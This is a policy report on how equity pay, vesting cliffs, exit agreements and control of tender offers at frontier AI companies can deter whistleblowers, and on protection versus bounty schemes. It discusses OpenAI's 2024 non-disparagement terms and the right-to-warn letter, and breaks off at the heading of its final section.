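# Protecting AI Lab Whistleblowers' Equity and Paying Bounties for Reports of Risk

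## How AI company employees are paid, and what reporting a danger can cost them

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger at a company to a manager, a government body or the public. Employers have long been able to punish whistleblowers by firing them. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, can have additional power over their staff because they pay them largely in equity (shares or similar rights). Employees of a private company can usually sell their equity only when the company allows it. After several years, an employee may be a millionaire on paper and still depend on the employer's goodwill to turn any of that equity into cash.

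### Equity, vesting and the right to sell

Equity comes in several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price set on the day of the grant, so it is worth something only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions. For years, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which entitled the holder to part of the company's future profits. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a critique of a pending federal bill, describes OpenAI's pay as a mixture of RSUs and PPUs. The report comes partly from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies raise concerns.

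An equity grant vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments, usually over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a minimum period of service before anything vests, and the industry standard is twelve months. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. OpenAI presumably had technical and commercial risks in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a new employee who wants to tell the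 board that a safety test went badly.

Vested shares are still hard to turn into cash while a company is private. Anthropic (2026) warned in a February notice that any transfer of its stock without board approval was void, and that it would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. Most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes, and many add a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. Companies have commercial reasons for such rules, such as controlling who their shareholders are. But the rules leave employees waiting for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a set price from holders the company allows to take part. Staff at Google DeepMind are in a different position because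 shares in its parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded.

### How much money is involved

Gitau and colleagues put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is equity. These figures are a rough guide because the engineers reported their own pay.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. The company spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month on compensation, and a total of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over a full year, that rate comes to about $1.28 million per person, more than twice the AIWI figure. The two figures don't really conflict, because AIWI's is a median for engineers and Kabir's is a company-wide average cost, which a few very large packages can raise substantially. OpenAI's spending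 is on a similar scale. *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, published by The Decoder, put the company's stock-based pay for 2025 at around $6 billion, nearly half of its projected revenue.

The illustrative employee in this report is an invented worker who earns $280,000 a year in cash and another $280,000 in vesting equity, a total close to AIWI's median. They also hold $2 million in vested shares that they cannot yet sell. That equals about seven years of cash salary. It would also take about seven years to accumulate at the current rate of vesting, so the figure assumes that early grants have risen in value, as they have for many people who joined these companies before their valuations soared. Using Kabir's average instead would roughly double the annual sums.

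### Where the money can be lost

Employees who leave before their cliff forfeit the equity they have worked for, even if they resign rather than being fired. In their first year, on the same pay and with a six-month cliff, the illustrative employee would have worked for about $93,000 of equity after four months and own none of it. Two months later, $140,000 would vest at once. With a twelve-month cliff, $280,000 would depend on staying until the final day.

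An employee dismissed later in their career loses their salary and any unvested equity. If two years of grants remain, the employee forfeits $560,000 at the present share price, and six months without work costs another $140,000 in cash. Many option plans also give departing employees only a short period, often about ninety days, to exercise their options. To do so, they must pay the purchase price, and perhaps tax, for shares they are not allowed to sell. Employees on employer-sponsored visas also depend on the job for their right to live in the United States, and Gitau and colleagues stress that many of the workers who might report safety violations hold such visas.

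Vested shares are probably safe at this point at most companies. OpenAI was the exception that drew public attention. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, news broke in 2024 that OpenAI had required departing staff to either sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up equity they had already vested. (A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts.) One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI apologised and promised to take the terms out of future contracts. For the illustrative employee, such terms would put the whole $2 million at risk on the day they leave, when they are also most likely to have concerns to raise.

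A company can still bar an employee who keeps their shares from selling them in the next tender offer. The employee would own the same shares as before but could not sell them to pay for a mortgage or a lawyer. They would also bear the risk of the share price for as long as the exclusion lasts. A fall of one third before the next opportunity to sell would cost them about $667,000. Because the price could also rise, the loss from exclusion is hard to estimate and therefore hard to prove.

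A public listing eventually removes this control over sales. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that its Class A shares had no public market before then. Insiders at a newly listed company normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some time after the listing. Anthropic's terms let non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that an amended filing had capped first-day sales at 10% of that group's locked-up securities. The lock-up ends for further batches between mid-December and early February, and for the rest over the following year.

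If the cap applied evenly to everyone, the illustrative employee could sell $200,000 of stock on the first day and would have to hold the other $1.8 million. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30. A holding worth $1.8 million at the opening price would have lost about $375,000 in value in three days of trading, for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. The first-day group included former employees, though a company could have written a schedule that favoured those who stayed. Once the lock-up ends, the employer has financial leverage only through the job and the unvested grants.

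### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, also publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

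Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. By his account, staff had to stay six months before any equity vested, so he left with none. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported this the next day. The size of his grant is not public. At the illustrative employee's pay, staying silent for two more months would have been worth $140,000.

Nobody appears to have retaliated against him, and there was no dismissal, threat or hostile exit agreement for a court to examine. The vesting schedule alone meant that he could leave and speak in September and forfeit the grant, or wait until November and keep the first part of it. A warning about a model that is about to be released can lose most of its usefulness in those two months. Nobody can know how many other people have faced the same choice and decided to wait.

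The forfeiture gave Coxon an answer to sceptics, who have often dismissed AI companies' talk of catastrophe as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. An employee with shares would profit from that impression, but Coxon could say, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested.

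Coxon's decision to give up money is evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his claims are correct. Even the evidence of sincerity is limited, because he still holds equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor, although he criticised OpenAI too. His posts had also passed 115 million views by the time Mills published the detail about vesting, so the sacrifice cannot account for much of their reach.

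### Shielding a reporter and paying a reporter

People often confuse two policies that would change the sums above. Protection is meant to leave someone who makes a good-faith report no poorer than a colleague who kept quiet. A report is in good faith if the person making it reasonably believes it to be true, even if it proves mistaken. A bounty rewards a reporter whose information proved useful, usually with a share of the penalty that the government collects.

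With full protection, the illustrative employee would keep the $2 million, be able to sell on the same days as everyone else, and recover the salary and grants lost to an unlawful dismissal, but would gain nothing extra. A bounty might be worth more than all of that, or nothing after years of waiting, depending on how investigators judged the tip. Protection therefore matters most to people who are afraid of losing what they have, and it has to cover honest mistakes to be useful to them. A bounty can motivate people whom protection does not, including those who expect the rest of the industry to shun them whatever a court decides.

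Most of the specialised federal statutes on whistleblowing only protect whistleblowers, and the Institute for Law & AI counts only a few that add substantial financial incentives. Some proposals fall between protection and reward. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting for victims of retaliation, which would immediately give them the equity due in later years. They liken its effect on people's willingness to report to that of bounties from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

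Neither equity protection nor a bounty, in its usual form, would have helped Coxon, because he suffered no retaliation and supplied no evidence that led to a fine. Having no vesting cliff would have helped him. A bounty would also have undermined his claim to have nothing to gain, and even good protection would have weakened it a little. That loss of credibility seems acceptable, because if warnings are believed only when they ruin the people who give them, only people who can withstand the loss will come forward.

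### Dangers that break no law

A more basic difficulty for both policies is that whistleblower law developed to protect employees who discover that their company is breaking a rule and tell the authorities. Private-sector workers in the United States have no general federal protection and rely on state law and federal statutes for particular industries and subjects. The most important of these laws for AI has been section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It is a strong statute that covers reports made to a government agency or within the company, but only if they concern a violation of a law or regulation.

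The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal testing shows that, with a little manipulation, it will give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A tester who takes the results to the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release itself was illegal, and it may well not have been, because the field has few binding rules. Ganz and Koch (2026) make the same point more generally in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, writing that nobody can report a violation if there is no law against the conduct. Coxon's warning was of this type. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

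Some states now protect reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, protects reports of certain catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

Whistleblower law still fits AI safety work poorly in other ways. Safety researchers find hazards as part of their normal duties, and Ganz and Koch warn that in some states an employer can argue that such a person was merely doing their job, not blowing the whistle. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Test results about a danger that breaks no law may well be trade secrets, and a tester who hands them over cannot count on that immunity. American law also offers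 little to people who go straight to the public, as Coxon did. Gitau and colleagues call protection for that step unprecedented in the country.

A legislature can forbid retaliation against someone who reports a lawful danger, as SB 53 does for the largest dangers. But a bounty paid as a share of a penalty can't reward that person if there is no penalty. In the biological weapons example, if the release broke no law, there would be no fine from which to pay the tester.

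## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the right-to-warn demands

An employee whom no statute protects can still speak out if they are willing to resign first. For several years, OpenAI's exit terms put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they did so. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed these terms on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and her second story for the news site Vox reproduced the main documents five days later. Many of the clauses look fairly ordinary on their own, and a lawyer who read only the equity agreement, or only the letter that came with a resignation, could easily have missed their combined effect.

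### From the equity agreement to the exit papers

OpenAI's staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) gave anyone who left sixty days to sign a general release of claims, which normally waives the right to sue over anything that has happened so far. Anyone who missed the deadline lost all their units, including the vested ones, and had to repay any distributions received since leaving.

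The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI thus claimed the power to decide what the release would contain, perhaps years after an employee had accepted the equity. The agreement listed a few rights that a release could not reduce, such as claims over events after the departure, but freedom to speak was not among them.

When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter that repeated the sixty-day condition. The release was a separate document and went far beyond a waiver. Companies commonly pay departing staff something extra for promises of this kind, but OpenAI offered only to let employees keep their vested units, which they had already earned as pay.

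In exchange, the employee gave up all claims the law allows a person to waive, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing and claims they did not yet know they had. They promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements or statements about safety. They also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its investors, suppliers and present or future staff. A cautious person might read this as covering a public warning that deterred recruits.

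Another paragraph required them to keep the terms of the release secret forever. They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people talked. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would have violated it. The published wording covers the agreement's "terms" rather than its existence, but it is hard to see how anyone could have explained their silence without disclosing one of those terms.

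If the employee broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal fees. An employee could therefore lose the equity by not signing within sixty days, or by signing and later saying something critical. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or bound to keep quiet, and recruits could not learn from former staff what they would face on leaving.

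The release made exceptions for giving information to state and federal agencies, taking part in their investigations, and exercising any rights to collective action that labour law does not let people waive. But employees gave up any right to money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, and any further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an investigation. A complaint to the SEC that July concerned restrictions of this kind. An exception for agencies does little for someone worried about a danger that breaks no law, since there may be no agency responsible for acting on it.

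### Seven days to decide

The equity agreement gave people sixty days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to study them, the company insisted by email on the original deadline. When a second asked for two more weeks, the company warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and said it was doing things by the book.

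A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer who understands an unusual equity structure, and most of the former employees gave in. When one did hire a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, warning him in new papers that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

The table sets out the terms a drafter should look for in another company's papers, with a possible repair for each.

| Term | Danger to a reporter | Repair |
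|---|---|---|
| Vested equity depends on a release at departure | The company can demand new promises in return for past pay | Make vested equity unconditional, and pay separately for any release |
| The company decides what the release contains | The employee cannot know the price of leaving when they accept the grant | Attach the final form of the release to the grant |
| Non-disparagement or non-interference with no end date | True criticism puts the holding at risk for life | Delete both, or exempt any good-faith statement about risk |
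| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Nobody outside can discount the person's silence | Let the employee publish the terms |
| Recovery of equity for a breach | A single remark can cost the whole holding | Limit the company to damages it can prove |
| Waiver of money from agency proceedings | Reporting stays lawful but cannot pay | Expressly preserve every award and remedy |
| A signing period shorter than the equity deadline | The employee signs without advice | Use one deadline, of at least several weeks |

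No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI could have enforced its terms. An informal post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, argued that it could not, because contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other or demand a new promise without giving anything in return. The post was not based on a reading of the contracts. OpenAI could have answered that employees accepted the release condition, and its right to approve the wording, when they took the equity. An employee could have replied that an ordinary release of claims does not include a lifelong ban on criticism. The employee's argument seems better, but few people would want to risk their savings on it.

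A clause that is probably void can still keep people quiet. If the illustrative employee's lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance of defeating the clause, the employee still faces an expected loss of $400,000 on a $2 million holding, about seventeen months of cash salary. The release also sent disputes to private arbitration, where the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

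Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME put it at about $2 million. The figures may differ because the units had no public price.

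In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife decided, after much thought, that his future freedom to speak mattered more than the money. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. Because he refused, he could criticise the company and, since he had never accepted the secrecy clause, confirm in public what he had turned down. He still could not discuss everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement from his time as an employee still bound him.

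Kokotajlo kept his equity, which he confirmed in May 2024, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. OpenAI publicly renounced the threat on May 17 and 18, after Piper's story, while anyone who had resigned in April had until at least the end of May before the sixty days ran out. The fact that he kept his equity therefore doesn't show that the threat was empty. Nobody knows what would have happened to his units if the story had not appeared, and when he made his decision he had good reason to think they were gone.

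Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, says in an account summarised by Mowshowitz that the company fired him shortly before nearly $1 million in equity was due to vest, then offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents. He refused. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the company also told him he would only have received a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz found no denial from OpenAI, but this is only one side of the story.

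Aschenbrenner's case is very different from Kokotajlo's in contract law, because OpenAI was offering him equity he did not yet own, and a court would probably see that as an ordinary bargain. Accepting the offer would have had much the same effect on public knowledge. A rule that protects only vested equity would still let a company offer unvested equity in exchange for silence, and would give it some reason to dismiss a troublesome employee before the vesting date.

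### Altman's statement and the release memo

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on May 18 that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He apologised for the cancellation provision and said he had not known about it but should have.

No evidence of a cancellation has emerged, so the first claim may well be true. But it is a weak defence, because a threat that nearly everyone obeys seldom has to be carried out. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019, so the threat could be effective for about five years without OpenAI cancelling any units.

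The claim of ignorance is harder to reconcile with the documents. Altman signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023, and Vox found that all three signatures on its final page were his. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, but he had signed the exit letter that spelled out the sixty-day condition. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew about the terms, because a chief executive can sign a long agreement without reading every clause. But they do show that the terms went through the company's top executives and weren't just the work of human resources.

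Altman's statement also dealt only with cancellation for refusing to sign. Under the Aestas agreement OpenAI had several other ways to reach a former employee's money:

- It could remove a member whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be materially adverse to its interests, then reduce that person's units to zero at its sole discretion. The cancellation would take effect from the date of the conduct that prompted the removal, so the person might have to repay later distributions as well.
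- It could buy out a former employee at any time, for cash equal to the fair market value of the units. A buyout is not a clawback, but it would let the company end someone's stake just before an expected rise in price.
- It could choose who took part in a tender offer.

Vox describes the first power as covering any employee the company terminated, but the agreement limited it to particular grounds for removal. The term "materially adverse" is still vague enough to worry anyone who plans to criticise the company.

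On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement promises, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers.

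The memo was a large concession that went well beyond Altman's first statement, because it covered people who had already signed and did not require them to ask. A careful lawyer would still want more than a memo, because the release could be changed only in a writing signed by both parties. A court might well hold OpenAI to such a public promise, but a former employee with $2 million at stake should not have to litigate the point. A short signed amendment would have settled it and could also have cancelled the secrecy clause by name. The memo, as Bloomberg reported it, also did not give up the powers of removal and buyout in the Aestas agreement or promise equal access to tender offers.

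### The right-to-warn letter

Kokotajlo and a group of colleagues used the attention to ask for more than the repair of one company's paperwork. On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on all advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
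2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to the same bodies or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

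Eleven current or former OpenAI employees signed the letter, along with one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation.

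Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of these companies. This is consistent with the idea that people find it easier to speak when their employer does not control the sale of their equity, though one case cannot prove it. Nanda had no complaint about a current or former employer, and signed to make clear that the demands were not aimed only at OpenAI.

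The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than outsiders about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until that changed, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. However, confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, and whistleblower law seldom covered dangers that were legal. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group without charge, similarly told the New York Times that employees are an important line of safety defence, which is lost if they cannot speak without retribution.

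Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was less impressed, and pointed out how little the group alleged. The only specific complaint it found was Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He also said some OpenAI staff believed that version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the test used any OpenAI model. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group gave so few specifics. If so, the Bing dispute illustrates how the public is left with one person's recollection against a company's denial when insiders can voice alarm but can't produce documents.

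### Testing the first three demands

The demand about agreements and equity is the easiest to turn into a contract. Its most useful word is "hindering", which covers more than cancelling vested equity. A ban on hindering the benefit would also have prohibited OpenAI from excluding Kokotajlo from every future sale or buying him out when it suited the company.

The word "vested" weakens this commitment. Jacob Coxon, who had no vested equity in Anthropic, would have gained nothing from it, and neither would Aschenbrenner. A current employee who criticises the company could also lose all their unvested grants without the company breaching the commitment. A policy based on the letter should therefore extend the ban on retaliation to cover unvested grants, new grants and the timing of a dismissal.

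They should also define "risk-related", since a company could otherwise argue that complaints about a rushed release schedule concern management, not risk. A company that deletes its non-disparagement clause may still be able to restrict criticism through other terms. OpenAI's release agreement defined proprietary information broadly enough to include the company's staffing, practices and philosophies. Under that definition, someone who reported that the safety team had lost half its people would have disclosed proprietary information.

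Anonymity is useful but easily lost. OpenAI told the New York Times that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline, which may well be enough for a complaint about expenses. The signatories wanted a process whose anonymity staff could verify, and which would send reports to recipients outside the company as well as to the board. Employees have little reason to trust a promise of anonymity from the company that runs their computers, and Aschenbrenner's account suggests that a report to the board can get back to management.

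Even a perfect technical system cannot hide someone who reports details that few people know. If five people saw the results of a biological weapons test, a detailed report narrows the search to those five. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company can say it did not know who had complained. A good process would let the reporter give their name to the outside organisation, which could later confirm to a court that they had reported before the company acted against them.

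The demand for a culture of open criticism is the least enforceable, because nobody can sue a company for having the wrong culture. A lawyer can use only the permission to speak to the public, and its value depends on how broadly the exception for "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests" is read. A narrow reading keeps model designs and training methods private. If the exception covers everything that OpenAI called proprietary, it leaves little to say publicly except general opinions about AI. Mowshowitz thought the first three demands should be uncontroversial, but wished the signatories luck with this one.

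### The dispute over public disclosure

The last demand drew the most serious opposition, because it would protect people who publish confidential information. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, agreed with the spirit of the letter and thought some whistleblower protection sensible. But he argued that disclosures from frontier labs can be "outright dangerous" however good the motive, and that the demand would in effect leave safety staff free to make them whenever they judged it right. He thought it would have been enough to protect discussion of risk that doesn't reveal confidential information.

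Achiam also wrote that employees of AI companies had long been free to talk in public about the chance of catastrophe, and that company leaders had supported this on the understanding that nobody leaked. If that trust breaks down, safety work is likely to suffer. Managers who expect leaks can keep safety researchers away from the most sensitive results or avoid hiring them, which leaves fewer insiders who could warn anyone.

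Some of this overlooks the limits that Hilton and colleagues put in their text. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once there is an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. They wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns straight to the public only if no such process existed. A company that objects to employees going public could therefore largely prevent it by creating that process.

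The history of the exit agreements also weakens the argument about trust. Staff may have been free to discuss extinction in general terms, but for five years OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Criticism of a particular employer is much more useful to a regulator than an estimate of the probability of extinction. Mowshowitz doubted that leaking was the only speech OpenAI would not tolerate, noting that its current employees did not talk in public as though they were free to say anything else.

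Achiam's objection about judgement is stronger. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed. A board might read a report carefully, take advice and disagree, and the reporter could sincerely regard that as failure. The signatories also did not list information that nobody should ever publish. Model weights, the working details of an unrepaired security flaw and instructions for making a pathogen would all be "risk-related confidential information", and a later finding that the employee was mistaken could not make them secret again.

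Careful drafting could remove much of the dispute, as the earlier biological weapons example shows. To warn people, the tester needs to say that the model failed a biological weapons test, that the company knew, and that the company is releasing the model anyway. This information is probably confidential, so Achiam's narrower policy would forbid disclosing it. But the tester does not need to publish the prompts or the model's answers, which are the dangerous part. Those can go to a government body or an outside expert who can keep them secure.

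A workable commitment would therefore protect employees who publicly disclose that a danger exists and how the company responded, but it would exclude a short list of hazardous technical details. The employee would need to reasonably believe that there was a serious risk. Internal reporting would count as having failed after, say, thirty days without a substantive answer, or sooner if the release is due sooner. If the board gave reasons for disagreeing, a separate rule would be needed, perhaps requiring a second opinion from the independent organisation before anyone goes public. Companies would still dislike this, and some employees would still misjudge what they had seen. But there would be limits on what employees could disclose and when, and companies could no longer keep a known danger secret by calling it confidential.

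Mowshowitz thought the signatories were asking a lot and that this demand was not obviously a good idea. He suggested instead that people should break some rules only in an extreme case and accept the consequences, leaving others to soften them afterwards. He called this a duty to warn rather than a right to warn, and said that ideally he would like something better. This approach would discourage careless leaks, but it would also leave the warning to people who can bear the consequences. Someone whose savings are mostly equity in the company they are warning about could lose nearly everything they own.

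## Keeping share sales open to former and dissenting employees

OpenAI's May 2024 memo left the company free to choose who could sell in its tender offers. A company with that choice can shut out a critic and still truthfully say that it has taken none of the critic's equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this control gives AI companies enormous leverage to make employees sign restrictive agreements.

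### How a tender offer works

OpenAI's share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024 shows how such sales usually work. The company finds a buyer and agrees on a price, often the price from its latest funding round. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that SoftBank paid $210 a share, in line with OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from October. Employees do not take part in the negotiation and can only accept the price or wait. The board then lifts its transfer restrictions for only the shares in the sale.

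Next, the company decides who is eligible. OpenAI let people sell if they had received their RSUs more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, when the company had more than 2,000 current staff. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock and had until December 24 to decide how much to offer.

The company also needs a rule for when holders offer more stock than the buyer wants. SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, and OpenAI said $2 billion was eligible for sale. If everyone had offered all their eligible stock, reducing every offer by the same proportion would have let each person sell 80% of it. OpenAI instead gave current employees priority up to the full $10 million and assured former employees of only $2 million each.

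Someone left out of a share sale has few alternatives. They can ask the board to approve a private sale, but the same board left them out. Some lenders lend against private shares, but the loans are usually expensive, and many equity plans forbid using the shares as collateral. They could sue, but the offer would probably close before the case ended.

### What one missed sale costs

Suppose that the illustrative employee resigns, criticises the company and wants to sell half of the $2 million holding in the next tender offer. The company leaves them out. A colleague with an identical holding sells half and receives $1 million. The next sale comes a year later, and by then the share price has either risen or fallen by 50%. Leaving tax aside, their positions would be:

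| | Price rises 50% | Price falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who sold half | $1 million in cash, $1.5 million in shares | $1 million in cash, $500,000 in shares |
| Excluded employee | $3 million in shares | $1 million in shares |
| Excluded employee compared with colleague | $500,000 richer on paper | $500,000 poorer |

If the share price rises after an employee is excluded from a sale, the company can tell a court that the exclusion left the employee better off. Recent price rises would often support that argument. OpenAI's valuation, for example, more than tripled in the ten months after the SoftBank sale. But the employee has still gone a year without $1 million, just after giving up a salary. They may have had to borrow, move house or accept a settlement they would otherwise have refused. If the price falls, they have lost $500,000, and the company can reply that nobody could have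 predicted the fall. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might treat the value of private equity as too speculative to compensate.

Repeated exclusion is much worse. If the employee would accept 20% less for the shares for each year they had to wait to sell, the $2 million holding would be worth $1.6 million to them with a one-year wait, about $655,000 with five years and about $215,000 with ten. The 20% discount is an assumption, and someone with other savings would use a smaller one. Still, an exclusion with no end date could cost this employee most of what forfeiture would, even though they would still own every share.

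### OpenAI's rules before and after June 2024

OpenAI used this power as a threat in at least one case, warning a departing employee in its 2024 exit papers that he would be shut out of future tender offers. Even former employees on good terms had worse access than current staff. CNBC, reprinted by Newsio (2024), reported three tender rounds, in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. OpenAI was also planning rounds in which holders could donate equity, probably for active employees only.

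In at least two OpenAI tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to a later CNBC report reprinted by Newsio (2024). The lower limit would not have hurt the illustrative employee, who could have sold everything in one round. A former colleague with $10 million would have needed five rounds, and OpenAI had held only three in almost three years.

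OpenAI changed the policy in June 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over its exit papers, and told staff that current and former employees would participate equally in its annual tender offers. Goldman writes that earlier offers had also penalised former employees who joined competitors. The SoftBank sale was more open, and former employees could sell in the same round as everyone else, with the same nominal limit. But current staff had priority, so former employees were treated equally only if SoftBank's money was enough to buy all the shares offered.

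To see how much that priority could matter, suppose that former employees had held $600 million of the $2 billion and that everyone had offered all their shares. Current employees would have sold their full $1.4 billion, and former employees could have sold only $200 million, a third of what they had offered. Reducing everyone's sales by the same percentage would have let former employees sell $480 million. The guarantee of $2 million each would have limited the loss for people with small holdings.

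### Sales in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's later sales were much larger. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that August on a plan for current and former employees to sell to a group including SoftBank, Thrive Capital and Dragoneer. The sale closed in October at $6.6 billion, valuing OpenAI at about $500 billion. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, reports that more than 600 current and former employees took part and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *IPO前再套现*, describes a further sale of about $7 billion in 2026, also open to former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion.

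Other companies now hold such sales. Smalera lists 2026 offers by the payments company Stripe in February, the AI startup Decagon in March and Anthropic in April, the last at a valuation of $350 billion. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June.

None of these reports identifies anyone whom a company excluded from a sale for criticizing it or making a safety report. The best evidence is still OpenAI's written threat, and no public evidence proves that OpenAI carried it out. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company with full discretion doesn't have to explain an exclusion. The person excluded may never learn why, and someone hoping to be admitted to the next sale has good reason not to complain.

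### Whether the law requires equal treatment

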